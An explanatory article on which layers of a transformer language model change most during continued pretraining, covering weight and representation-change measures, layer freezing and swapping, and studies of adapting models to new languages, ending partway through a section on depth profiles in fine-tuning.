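# Which Layers Change Most When a Language Model Undergoes Continued Pretraining

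## Continued pretraining and how change in a layer is measured

Continued pretraining means training an already pretrained language model further on raw text. Developers use it to teach a model a new language, improve its code or mathematics, or adapt it to a field such as medicine. It usually updates every weight in the network. A language model is a stack of layers, often several dozen, and some layers change more than others. Researchers disagree about which layers change most.

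There are four proposed answers to which layers change most. The first is that layers near the input and output change most, while the middle layers change little. The second is that change grows with depth and peaks in the last layers, a pattern that Billa (2026) looked for in fifteen models in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*. The third is the early layers, which Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) argue for using medical text in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*. The fourth is particular middle layers, or even single attention heads inside them.

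The disagreement matters more when the new text carries values. A model can be trained on value-laden data (documents that state, argue for or illustrate values or dispositions, including those of AI systems) by the same procedure as on Portuguese newspapers. If such training altered only the last few layers, one might suspect that the model had learned a style of speaking, which later training could easily overwrite. Change in the middle layers would look more like a change in how the model encodes a situation before words are chosen. Both readings assume that a layer's position indicates how deeply the model has absorbed the new text, an assumption that needs separate evidence.

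### The path of a token through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector by looking up a row in its embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The vector then passes through a series of blocks, which most papers simply call layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write what a block does as two additions:

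mid = x + Attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x′ = mid + MLP(mid)

x is the vector that enters the block and x′ is the vector that leaves it. The attention sublayer consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head computes a weight for every position up to the current one, multiplies the vectors at those positions by its own matrices, and adds the weighted sum to the current position. Information moves from one token to another only through attention. The feed-forward sublayer, or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix W_in, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix W_out. Ferrando and colleagues relay one common interpretation of the MLP as a kind of memory, in which the columns of W_in store patterns to detect and the rows of W_out store the information to add.

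Some models don't follow this order. In the Pythia family, attention and MLP take the same input, and the block adds both outputs at once. This difference matters in Billa's experiments.

The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per position. After the last block, the output head (or unembedding matrix) converts the final vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

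Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the activations at layer 20 include what layer 3 contributed. Changes in earlier layers during continued pretraining can therefore alter the activations at layer 20 even if that layer's own weights stay the same.

The embedding matrix and the output head have matching shapes, so a model can use one matrix for both. Press and Wolf recommended this practice, called weight tying, in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016). Tying saves a large share of the parameters in small models. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues calculate in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) that the embedding matrices hold 73.4% of all parameters in the 70-million-parameter Pythia, against about 9.2% in the 2.8-billion-parameter version. Larger models tend to keep two matrices. Qwen3 ties them in models of up to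 4 billion parameters and separates them from 8 billion. Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 also keep them separate, while *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 among the models that tie them.

Any claim about the ends of the network depends on whether the model ties its input and output tables. In a tied model they are the same numbers, so one can't change without the other. The two roles also affect the shared matrix unequally. Lopardo and colleagues compared a tied and an untied training run of OLMo-1B. After the best linear fit, the tied matrix resembled the untied run's output matrix (mean cosine similarity 0.719) more than its input matrix (0.525). They attribute this to the output side's gradients, which determine how each weight is updated and are dominated by the output side early in training. After 20,000 steps of the untied run, the output matrix had changed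 more from its starting values (cosine similarity about 0.56) than the input matrix had (0.87).

The tied and untied runs used different versions of the training corpus, which weakens the comparison a little. More importantly, these results all come from training from scratch. Lopardo and colleagues also observed that the two matrices later settle to similar rates of change, and continued pretraining starts from that later state. The early imbalance therefore does not prove that the output head will change more when training resumes.

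### What counts as continued pretraining

A text-generating model learns by predicting each token from the tokens before it. Training lowers the loss

L = −Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where the sum runs over every token in the text. Continued pretraining keeps this loss and changes the text. Encoders, the family of models that includes BERT, read a passage in both directions at once, so their training hides some of the tokens and asks for those instead. Continued pretraining of an encoder usually keeps this masked loss.

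Supervised fine-tuning instead trains on example prompts, each paired with a desired response. Its loss usually has the same form but is commonly summed over only the response tokens, so the model isn't trained to predict the prompt. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) note in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* that the datasets are also much smaller, often by orders of magnitude. Billa's title mentions fine-tuning, but one of his training objectives for text-generating models is ordinary next-token prediction. Judged by its loss, that training is a short continued pretraining.

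Midtraining is continued pretraining on a selected mix of documents, done between the main pretraining run and the post-training that turns the model into an assistant. *OctoThinker* (2025) notes that the term has no agreed definition and reportedly comes from an OpenAI job advertisement in mid-2024. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that one developer used it for adding languages and long documents, another for a gradual shift in the data, and a third for a period of training on better text with a falling learning rate (the size of each training step).

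*OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the midtraining of OLMo 2, a well-documented case. The model trains under a decaying learning rate on Dolmino, a mix of a high-quality subset and mathematics data. The high-quality subset includes academic papers and Wikipedia text carried over unchanged from pretraining. It also includes FLAN, a collection of instructions with answers, so raw text and fine-tuning data are not cleanly separated in practice.

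The carried-over documents are replay data, which is text like the original pretraining data, mixed in so that the model forgets less. According to Tu and colleagues, Llama 3's developers gave new datasets a 30% weight and kept 70% for the default pretraining blend. Liu and colleagues use replay to distinguish midtraining from continued pretraining, and apply the second term only when the training data includes no general text. Tu and colleagues add the criterion that midtraining inherits the main run's learning-rate schedule. But Liu and colleagues concede that both are often just additional next-token training, and in the wider sense of the term both are continued pretraining.

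Replay has measurable effects. Liu and colleagues trained small Pythia models on web text and introduced code in two ways: as 20% of the mix from 12.6 billion tokens onward, or as all of the data from 83 billion tokens onward. After fine-tuning, the models trained on the mix had lower loss on both code and ordinary web text. The improvement cannot be attributed to replay alone, because the schedules also differ in timing, and the paper reports that timing and mixture weight interact strongly. Two studies of layer change may train on the same new language and still change the network differently because only one of them mixed in old text.

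### Change in the weights

The most direct measure compares a layer's weights before and after training. Subtract the old matrix from the new one to get ΔW, square every entry, add the squares, and take the square root. The result is the Frobenius norm ‖ΔW‖, the absolute weight change. Dividing by the size of the original weights gives the relative weight change:

relative weight change = ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖

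Absolute and relative measures of change can rank layers differently. Suppose one layer's weights have norm 100 and move by 2, while another's have norm 10 and move by 1. The first layer moved twice as far in absolute terms, but its change was 2% of its norm, compared with 10% for the second. Researchers must also decide which weights to group together. Billa sorts the weights of a 12-layer model into 13 groups, one for each layer and one for the embeddings.

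Neither version shows whether the model computes anything new. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, and adjusting every matrix that touches it to match, would change almost every weight but leave the model's behaviour exactly as it was. Continued pretraining is unlikely to produce a complete rotation like this, since it starts from the old weights and takes small steps, but the possibility is still a good reason to look at activations as well.

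### Change in the representations

A researcher measures representational change by running a fixed set of probe texts through the model before and after training. At a chosen layer, each text yields one vector, such as the average of its token vectors. These vectors form the rows of a matrix X for the old model and a matrix Y for the new one, with a column for each dimension. Billa uses 290 probe texts and measures at seven depths, while Touchent and de la Clergerie use 500 held-out medical texts for their French models.

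Subtracting X from Y directly would bring back the rotation problem. The usual remedy is linear CKA (centered kernel alignment), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks. After subtracting from each column its mean, one computes

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

with Frobenius norms throughout. Goerttler and Obermayer (2022), in *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations*, explain the idea as two steps. Within each model, compare every text with every other text, which gives a table of similarities. Then compare the two tables. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between the tables, and it runs from 0 to 1. Studies of training usually report 1 − CKA, so that a higher number means more change.

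An invented example with four texts and two dimensions shows what the score picks up.

| Text | Before training | After a rotation | After a regrouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| French recipe | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| English recipe | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | (1, −2) |
| French contract | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) | (−1, 2) |
| English contract | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | (−1, −2) |

Before training, topic separates the texts more than language does, so the two recipes are close together, and so are the two contracts. The second set of coordinates is the first rotated by 90 degrees. In the third set, language separates the texts more than topic does. Both sets of coordinates after training contain the same four points, (±1, ±2), and differ only in which text is at each point.

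Every column already averages zero, so no centring is needed. XᵀX has 16 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √(16² + 4²) = √272. YᵀY has the same norm for both trained versions, so the denominator is 272 in both comparisons. For the rotation, the non-zero entries of YᵀX are 16 and −4. Their squares add up to 272, so CKA is 272/272 = 1. For the regrouping, the non-zero entries are 8 and 8. Their squares add up to 128, so CKA is 128/272, or about 0.47.

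Rotation preserves all the dot products between texts, but regrouping changes them, which explains the result. The French recipe and the English recipe have a dot product of 3 before training, 3 after the rotation and −3 after the regrouping. For the French recipe and the French contract, the values are −3, −3 and 3.

CKA is also unchanged by uniform scaling. One could argue that a score should ignore every invertible linear transformation, including uneven stretching, because the next layer could undo it. But Kornblith and colleagues prove that when a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are texts, such a score is the same for any two representations of full rank. BERT-base, one of the models Billa studies, meets this condition, with 768 dimensions per layer and only 290 texts.

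Procrustes distance deals with rotation in another way. It finds the rotation or reflection that brings Y as close as possible to X and then measures the gap that remains. *Geometric Stability* (2026) sets out the computation: centre both matrices, divide each by its Frobenius norm, find the best rotation R from a singular value decomposition (a standard way of splitting a matrix into directions and their strengths), and compare X with the rotated Y. In symbols,

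d(X, Y) = min over R of ‖X − YR‖, and d² = 2 − 2‖XᵀY‖∗,

where ‖·‖∗ is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. In the example, dividing by the norms means dividing XᵀY by 20. The rotated version has singular values 16 and 4, so the nuclear norm is 20/20 = 1 and the distance is 0. The regrouped version has 8 and 8, which gives 16/20 = 0.8, a squared distance of 0.4 and a distance of about 0.63.

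Papers report Procrustes distance either unsquared or squared, so readers should check which form each paper uses before comparing values. Billa reports the unsquared distance, which has a maximum of √2, while *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) uses the square, which has a maximum of 2. Procrustes distance and CKA can also indicate different amounts of change in the same layer, because CKA squares the singular values and so gives more weight to the strongest directions.

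### What to compare a change with

A score of 0.05 or 0.2 is hard to interpret on its own. Goerttler and Obermayer found that early layers changed less than later ones even in small image networks trained from random starting weights. They warn against drawing conclusions from a small early-layer change without another setup to compare it with.

One such comparison is the seed-noise control, in which a researcher trains the same model twice on the same text and changes only the random seed. The two results will not match exactly because the seed determines incidental choices, such as which units the training procedure switches off at a given step (dropout), which tokens it hides, or the order of the documents. The difference between the two runs shows how much each layer varies by chance. Touchent and de la Clergerie kept the data order fixed, so their two control runs differed only in dropout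 and in the hidden tokens. For each layer, they divided the difference they were studying by the seed-noise difference. A ratio of 1 means that the layer's difference is no larger than the one produced by changing the seed.

Dividing each layer's change by its seed noise can reverse a ranking. For example, a late layer might have a change of 0.20 and seed noise of 0.18, while an early layer has a change of 0.05 and seed noise of 0.005. The late layer moved four times as far, but its ratio is only about 1.1, compared with 10 for the early layer. The raw change is therefore the better measure of where the network moved, while the ratio is better for finding where this particular training had a distinct effect.

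Studies also use different baselines. Ding and colleagues call a difference detectable only if it exceeds the difference between networks trained from separate random starting weights. This threshold is much higher than one based on two continuations of the same checkpoint. Studies also differ in which models they compare. Billa compares a model before and after training, whereas Touchent and de la Clergerie compare two models that continued from the same base with different objectives, which does not measure change from the base.

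### Freezing and swapping

All of these measures describe the size of a change. To find out what the change does, researchers intervene on the layers.

Freezing holds chosen layers fixed while the rest of the network trains. Touchent and de la Clergerie do this by setting the gradients of those layers to zero at every step. In a 22-layer encoder, they froze layers 0–7 in one run and layers 8–14 in another, then checked whether training still helped. If a model learns French just as well with its first eight layers frozen, those layers evidently did not need to change. They may still have contributed much of the improvement in the ordinary run, because the other layers in the frozen run had all of training to compensate.

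In swapping, the researcher copies chosen layers from one finished model into another and tests the hybrid without training it further. For example, the first eight layers of the French-trained model might replace those of the base model, or the reverse. The other layers can't adjust to compensate, so the test gives evidence about what the swapped layers carry in the finished model. However, a hybrid may fail at French simply because the swapped layers receive a residual stream from layers they never trained with. This is less likely when both models continue from the same base, since their residual streams start out with the same orientation.

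The two interventions can therefore give opposite results for the same eight layers without contradiction. If the model still learns French with those layers frozen, but loses it when their old weights are restored after an ordinary run, then it could have learned French in other layers but may have come to depend on those eight in the ordinary run.

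## The view that the two ends change and the middle is kept

Most of the evidence for this view comes from teaching models new languages. Swahili and English newspapers cover many of the same things, so a model that already handles English well may have fairly little to learn about the world from Swahili text. It still has to learn to convert Swahili words into concepts it already represents, and those concepts back into Swahili words. If the first conversion happens near the input and the second near the output, continued pretraining on Swahili should mostly change the two ends of the network.

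This picture goes back to two 2024 studies, *Do Llamas Work in English?* by Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, and *How Do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues. Owodunni and Kumar (2025) summarise it as three stages in *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models*. Early layers encode the input in its own language, middle layers work in the model's dominant language, often English, and the last layers convert the result back into the input's language.

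The evidence comes largely from the logit lens, which applies the output head to the vector leaving an earlier layer, instead of to the final vector, to see which tokens score highest. For example, when a Llama model translates the French word for "flower" into Chinese, the top token might be the English "flower" halfway through the network and change to the Chinese character only in the last few layers. According to *Positional Cognitive Specialization* (Salim, Ku and Pao, 2026), the main finding of Wendler and colleagues is that Llama models often pass through a shared representation in the middle layers before they generate the target language.

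It isn't settled whether that shared representation is English or neutral between languages. This is hard to determine with the logit lens, because the output head produces only tokens, so even a neutral concept would appear as a word in some language. The answer makes little difference to which layers change, since the middle layers would serve the same function for every language in either case.

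A bigger gap in the argument is that the three-stage account describes finished models, and the layers' roles in a finished model may not determine which layers change when training resumes. Researchers who apply the account to training have made three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that training the ends is enough to learn a language, that the ends change most when every layer is trained, and that the middle layers keep their original function afterwards.

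### Training only the ends

Salim and colleagues tested whether training only the layers at the ends is enough to teach Javanese and Sundanese to Llama 2 7B, a model with 32 layers. In each run they froze all but a chosen set of layers. In the front sweep they trained only the 2 layers nearest the input, then started again with 4, then 6, and so on up to all 32. The rear sweep did the same from the output end. A two-ended sweep split the trained layers equally between front and rear.

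They then tested the models on translating single words. Translating from French into Javanese requires the model to produce Javanese, while the reverse requires it only to understand Javanese. Training 10 rear layers gave high accuracy into Javanese, while training 10 front layers gave no improvement. From Javanese into French, front training quickly approached the accuracy of the fully trained model, while rear training barely helped until the trained layers extended into the front of the network. Rear training also did worse on sentiment analysis and primary-school exam questions, which mostly test comprehension.

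Next they kept the number of trained layers at eight and varied their position. They started with layers 0–3 and 28–31, then moved both groups inward four layers at a time until the groups met at layers 12–19. Word-translation accuracy fell as the trained layers moved inward. Training the outermost layers gave accuracy close to that of full training, while training the central layers gave about the same accuracy as the untrained model.

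The researchers named their method of training only the layers at the two ends CogSym. Training the outermost 25% of layers gave results within 2–3% of full fine-tuning on downstream tasks. They found the same pattern with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, to produce W + AB.

These results strongly support the claim that training the ends is enough, but the experiment was a favourable test of it. The training was supervised fine-tuning on 52,000 instructions translated from English by Google Translate, not continued pretraining on raw text. Llama 2 had probably seen much of the content in English already, which left the middle layers little to learn. Salim and colleagues also tested the model only on primary-school exam questions, because those for higher grades tend to require cultural knowledge that the instructions wouldn't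 teach. Raw Javanese text would contain names, events and customs that English text rarely mentions, and the experiment doesn't show which layers a model would need to change to learn them.

The layer budget also leaves out the input and output tables. The front sweep trained the embeddings, the rear sweep trained the output head, and CogSym trained both, so "25% of layers" understates how much of the model was free to change. Training the tables can't explain the whole pattern, since accuracy kept rising as the researchers added layers to a sweep that trained the same table throughout.

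Salim and colleagues also used a single training seed, so it is unknown how much their results would vary between seeds. This variation is unlikely to explain the contrast between front and rear training, which is large and appears in both languages, but it could more easily explain a gap of 2–3%.

One comparison raises doubts about using the three-stage account to guide training. Earlier research had found that neurons responding mainly to one language were concentrated at the two ends of the model. Salim and colleagues ranked layers by how many of these neurons each contained, using lists for Chinese, French, Indonesian and Spanish, and trained the top-ranked layers. The resulting models did poorly because the ranking favoured the rear layers and neglected the front ones. A ranking by Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to small changes in a layer's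 weights, selected layers at both ends and performed about as well as CogSym.

Owodunni and Kumar ran a test closer to real continued pretraining. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on raw text in Galician, Swahili or Urdu, using about 1.2 billion tokens per language and no replay data. Their method, LayRA, puts LoRA adapters in the first ten layers and the last two, trains the embeddings and output head, and freezes everything else. They compared it with training all the weights, with using LoRA in every layer, and with fully training only the first and last layers, the embeddings and the output head.

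The XCOPA results after training on Swahili illustrate the trade-off. XCOPA tests commonsense reasoning with two-choice questions, so guessing would score about 50%.

| What was trained | English | Spanish | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 87.0 | 81.4 | 55.0 |
| All weights | 72.0 | 57.4 | 66.8 |
| First and last layer, plus tables | 83.0 | 60.2 | 66.0 |
| LoRA in every layer | 88.0 | 70.6 | 66.2 |
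| LayRA | 87.0 | 69.6 | 64.6 |

In the third row, where only one layer at each end was trained, the model learned Swahili almost as well as when every weight was trained. This supports the claim that training the ends is enough, here with ordinary text as the training data.

The same row also shows that freezing every layer between the first and the last didn't protect the model's Spanish, which fell by 21 points. Presumably the altered first layer and embeddings no longer passed Spanish text to the middle layers in a form they could use as well as before.

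LayRA and LoRA applied to every layer both kept far more Spanish. Owodunni and Kumar conclude that LayRA forgets considerably less than ordinary LoRA, but the difference in their Llama results is smaller than that suggests. Averaged over all the languages tested, including the new one, LayRA ranged from 0.65 points worse than LoRA to 1.21 points better, depending on the benchmark and the training language. Most of the protection against forgetting in these experiments seems to come from the small, low-rank updates, with the choice of layers adding a little on some tests.

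The ten-and-two split also came from experiment rather than from the three-stage account. Owodunni and Kumar tested one to ten layers at each end on Swahili and kept the combination that best balanced learning and forgetting. Other developers have since copied it. *Enemray* (2026), which adapts a model to Hassaniya Arabic, puts adapters on the first ten and last two layers of a 42-layer decoder during continued pretraining and leaves the other 30 unchanged. In the supervised stage that follows, it puts adapters on every layer.

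### How far each part moves when everything is free

Even if training only the two ends of a model is enough to adapt it, a run that updates every weight may not change mainly the ends. Researchers can find out only by doing such a run and measuring how much each layer changes.

In *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining Qwen2.5-3B on 200,000 Tibetan texts, then fine-tuned it on 50,000 instruction and translation examples. They computed the absolute weight change for each of 435 components.

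After continued pretraining, the mean change across components was 2.29, the median 0.891 and the maximum 28.6, about 32 times the median. The embeddings and the output head changed most, followed by the gate projections of the MLPs in layers 21–23, which the researchers describe as middle to late layers. Gate projections are extra matrices that control how much of each W_in output passes through the MLP.

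This result fits the two-ends view, but it supports that view less strongly than it appears to, partly because the change in a matrix with more entries has a larger absolute norm even when each entry moves equally little. The embedding table is usually the largest matrix in a model of this size, and Chen and colleagues didn't divide by the size of the original weights.

The abstract attributes the weight analysis to Qwen3-4B, but the rest of the paper describes training Qwen2.5-3B. The name in the abstract is probably a mistake, since the analysis compares checkpoints from before and after the Tibetan training, and the paper describes no such training for Qwen3-4B. Both models use a single matrix for the embeddings and the output head. The two components at the top of the list are therefore the same numbers counted twice, and the result can't show that the input end and the output end changed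 separately.

In the Tibetan result, layers 21–23 changed most after the token tables, rather than the first few and last few layers that one would expect on the three-stage account. The result is therefore better evidence for large changes in the token tables than for large changes in the outer layers.

Chen and colleagues also report that the changes from continued pretraining and from fine-tuning correlate almost perfectly across components (r ≈ 1.0). They take this to mean that fine-tuning consolidated the earlier changes instead of overwriting them. Fine-tuning added a mean change of only 0.358. If they measured the fine-tuned model's change from the original base, that measurement includes the change from continued pretraining, and a near-perfect correlation would follow almost automatically. Even if they measured the two stages separately, the correlation would show only that the same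 components changed most in both, not that they changed in the same direction.

Tran, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Continued Pre-Training*, studied continued pretraining across several language families, scripts, model sizes and architectures. They also describe a network whose ends adapt, with "interface layers" that adjust to the new distribution of tokens and a "semantic hub" that preserves the ability to solve tasks. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they found that attention changed more than the feed-forward parts within the layers. The changes in attention also correlated more strongly with language-specific neurons.

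Outside the tables, Chen and colleagues found the largest changes in the MLPs, so the two results seem to conflict. Part of the conflict may come from the measure. MLP matrices usually have more entries than attention matrices, which tends to raise their absolute norms. The Tibetan ranking also picks out a few extreme components, so a few gate projections could rank highest even if attention changed more on average. The Tibetan study covers only one language and one model.

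Another reason Tran and colleagues emphasise attention is that an adapted model's performance dropped substantially when they replaced its attention components. This is evidence about what the changes do, which comparing norms cannot provide. It also fits attention's role in moving information between tokens, since languages differ in how they order and connect words. The MLPs probably contribute too, because a new language brings many new words, and MLPs are often thought to act as a kind of memory, so some of that vocabulary should be stored there.

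### Putting the old middle back

The remaining claim is that the middle layers keep their function after continued pretraining. A good way to test this is to replace the adapted model's middle layers with the base model's. If the claim is true, the adapted model should perform about as well as before.

Tran and colleagues report swapping layers between base models and their adapted versions. In one case, they exchanged 50% of the parameters and performance fell by only 0.3%. This would be hard to explain if adapting to the new language had reorganised the whole network. But the result doesn't show that the swapped half was unchanged. Its weights might have changed in ways that didn't affect the tested tasks, or that the remaining half didn't need.

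Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues had earlier used the same idea to build models. In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), they fine-tuned one copy of a model on a language and another on mathematics, then combined the outer layers of the first with the middle layers of the second. According to *Specializing Without Forgetting* (Ahuja and Blevins, 2026), the hybrid combined the two abilities. A later study by Bandarkar and Peng found similar benefits from freezing the middle layers or restoring them afterwards. Both studies relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning for a single kind of task and deliberately intervened on the middle layers, so neither shows that ordinary training on raw text would leave those layers unchanged.

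Ahuja and Blevins tested that with Gemma-3-4B, a model with 34 layers. They trained it on raw text in 32 languages from five families, 25 billion tokens in all. Then they moved chosen layers gradually back towards the base model. For a group of layers G, the weights became

θ_G(α) = θ_G(base) + α · (θ_G(trained) − θ_G(base)),

while all other layers kept their trained weights. At α = 1 nothing changes, and at α = 0 the group returns fully to its old weights.

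Reading-comprehension accuracy fell steadily, by 7.69 points in total, as α moved the 19 middle layers from their old weights to their trained ones. Accuracy should have changed little if the middle had kept its function. Continued pretraining had therefore changed the middle, and for the worse. Restoring the old weights in the first nine or the last six layers recovered less accuracy than restoring them in the middle.

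Ahuja and Blevins then restored six layers at a time. The table gives the change relative to the fully trained model, in percentage points for reading comprehension and in ChrF for translation. ChrF measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely a translation's character sequences match those of a reference translation.

| Layers restored | Reading comprehension | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | +2.2 | +0.26 |
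| 5–10 | +4.1 | +0.75 |
| 10–15 | +5.9 | −3.47 |
| 24–29 | −0.3 | −4.28 |
| 27–32 | +0.4 | −18.50 |
| 28–33 | +0.7 | −8.00 |

The late layers fit the three-stage account well. Restoring the last six layers (27–32) barely affected comprehension but badly damaged translation from English into the other languages, lowering scores in every family by between 3.57 and 15.77 ChrF. One would expect this if those layers had learned to produce the new languages.

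The early layers fit this view less well. If they had learned to process the new languages, restoring them should have harmed comprehension, but comprehension improved slightly. For translation into English, restoring the first nine layers improved scores for the Slavic, Germanic and Romance languages by up to 4.44 ChrF and lowered them for the Indic and Austronesian ones. Perhaps Gemma's early layers could already process most of the European languages, so changing them further disrupted more than it helped.

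Layers 10–15 are the hardest case for the two-ends view. Their changes harmed reading comprehension but seem to have helped translation somewhat. Part of the 3.47-point translation loss from restoring these layers may be an artefact of placing six old layers between new ones. Restoring all 19 middle layers improved translation into English in every family, although results in the other direction were mixed. The translation test for the six-layer windows combined both directions, so the figures don't contradict each other. Still, they make it hard to say that the middle contains only shared concepts that don't change when the model learns a new language.

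The case for protecting the middle layers during training is stronger. Ahuja and Blevins trained a separate model for each language family, with and without freezing layers 10–15. With those layers frozen, reading-comprehension accuracy averaged 71.1%, compared with 69.6% for ordinary training and 69.9% for the base model. The frozen-layer models still learned the languages, with a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 7.56, compared with 7.30 for ordinary training and 10.19 for the base model. For translation, they froze layers 5–10 instead, and the average score fell slightly, from 44.1 to 43.1 ChrF.

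These results come from one 4-billion-parameter model and one web corpus. From the same base model, the joint model trained on all 32 languages lost almost 10 points of reading comprehension on average, while the separate family models lost almost nothing. The joint model was also trained on five times as much text and on a different schedule, so the experiment doesn't show which difference caused the loss.

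### Leaving English out

The training mix can make this difference. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, trained models on Basque, Arabic or Indonesian, alone or with English making up 20% of the tokens. They wanted to know what the English contributed to learning the new language.

The Copain benchmark is meant to separate general ability from knowledge of a language. Each prompt shows a few solved examples, such as "85, 24, 63: 85", and the model must infer the rule (in this case, pick the largest number) and apply it to a new list. The prompts contain no instructions in any language. If shared middle layers handle everything that doesn't depend on a particular language, this kind of ability should survive a change of language.

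The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B on Basque. Averaging means that after every training step the weights moved part of the way back towards their previous values.

| Training | Perplexity | Basque tasks (%) | Copain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 23.64 | 27.43 | 44.67 |
| Basque and English | 3.35 | 34.14 | 43.43 |
| Basque only | 3.58 | 28.89 | 20.12 |
| Basque, with English in the first 10% of steps | 3.08 | 35.12 | 42.94 |
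| Basque only, with averaging | 2.98 | 34.89 | 42.66 |
| Basque only, with LoRA | 3.68 | 28.03 | 39.61 |

The models trained with and without English predicted Basque text about equally well, but the one trained without English gained little on Basque exam and reading questions and lost more than half of its score on Copain. Its Copain accuracy fell almost to zero within the first few steps and recovered only partly.

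The weights moved abruptly over the same period. After 100 steps, the model trained without English was 7 times as far from its starting weights as the model trained with English, and after 1,000 steps it was 15 times as far. It moved further in its first 10 steps than the other model did in the entire run. Adding English for only the first 1,000 steps prevented most of the loss, and averaging prevented it without any English. LoRA also preserved most of the Copain score, but the model hardly improved on the Basque questions, so keeping the weights close to the base isn't enough to learn the language well.

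The effect depends on how new the language is to the model. Llama 3.1 8B already predicted Basque well, and leaving English out lowered its scores by less than one point on both the Basque questions and Copain. Gemma-3 was already multilingual, which may be why Ahuja and Blevins' family models kept their comprehension. A study may therefore find that the middle is preserved partly because the change of data was mild.

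Elhady and colleagues averaged their distances over layers, and these averages don't show whether the middle moved more or less than the ends. The collapse on Copain could mean that training damaged the middle layers. It could also mean that the middle layers stayed largely intact but no longer received usable input from the early layers, as seems to have happened to Spanish in Owodunni and Kumar's model with only its first and last layers trained. Restoring the middle layers of the Basque-only model to their original weights and running Copain again would help distinguish the two explanations.

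## The view that change grows towards the output

Older studies of BERT, from around 2020, found that fine-tuning changed the layers near the output far more than those near the input. Experiments from 2026 found the same tendency in many kinds of model. These results differ from the two-ends view, in which a model's first layers should change along with its last. It is less clear whether continued pretraining follows this pattern, because most of the evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning or very short runs.

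### What fine-tuning did to BERT

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) trained the 12-layer BERT-base on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), finding the words in a passage that answer a question (SQuAD), and identifying the grammatical links between words (dependency parsing). They compared each layer before and after training using representational similarity analysis, a method closely related to CKA. For each layer, they measured the similarities between 5,000 tokens in both models, then correlated the two sets of similarities.

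The layers nearest the input changed very little on any task, but change began at different depths. After training on MNLI, even the second-to-last layer had a similarity of 0.84 with the original. The SQuAD model stayed close to the original through layer 7 and then diverged sharply. The parsing model began to diverge at layers 4 and 5.

Merchant and colleagues found a matching pattern when they froze the embeddings and a growing number of layers, starting from the input. MNLI accuracy held up until they also froze the last two layers. SQuAD performance fell noticeably once three or fewer layers could change, and parsing performance fell with fewer layers frozen. The parsing result is a little surprising, since earlier work had suggested that BERT already represents much of the grammar that parsing needs.

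Other studies of BERT-like encoders found broadly similar results. Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, found that the later layers of fine-tuned RoBERTa and ALBERT models resembled no layer of the original. ELECTRA, which learns to spot replaced words instead of filling in hidden ones, lacked the sharp division between early and late layers that the other two showed. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, found that fine-tuning largely preserved the spatial arrangement of the data points, so even clear changes adjusted the old representation rather than replacing it.

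Papers on continued pretraining, such as Touchent and de la Clergerie's, still cite the BERT result, but there are two reasons to apply it cautiously. First, fine-tuning BERT usually adds a new, untrained output layer, and the layers just below have to adapt to it, whereas continued pretraining keeps the existing output head. Second, Merchant and colleagues raised the possibility that the pattern came from the training procedure itself. If gradients shrink as they propagate back from the loss, the layers furthest from the output will change little, regardless of what the task requires.

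### Depth profiles in fifteen models

Billa took up that possibility after first measuring how general the pattern was. He carried out 240 training runs on fifteen models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Most were transformers, both encoders and text generators, and the other two were Mamba and RWKV, which process text with a running state instead of attention. For each run he measured Procrustes distance and CKA at seven depths, from one tenth of the way through the network to the last layer, and fitted a straight line to the results:

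Δ(d) = αd + β

Δ is the change, d is the relative depth and α is the slope. A slope of 0.2 in Procrustes distance, which has a maximum of √2, means the fitted change rises by 0.2 over the full depth of the network.

The slope was positive in 189 of the 190 runs in the main comparison, which covered nine of the smaller models, four or five training objectives for each, and five training set-ups. The exception was the code model CodeGen, which had a slope of −0.03 under one unusual combination of objective and set-up.

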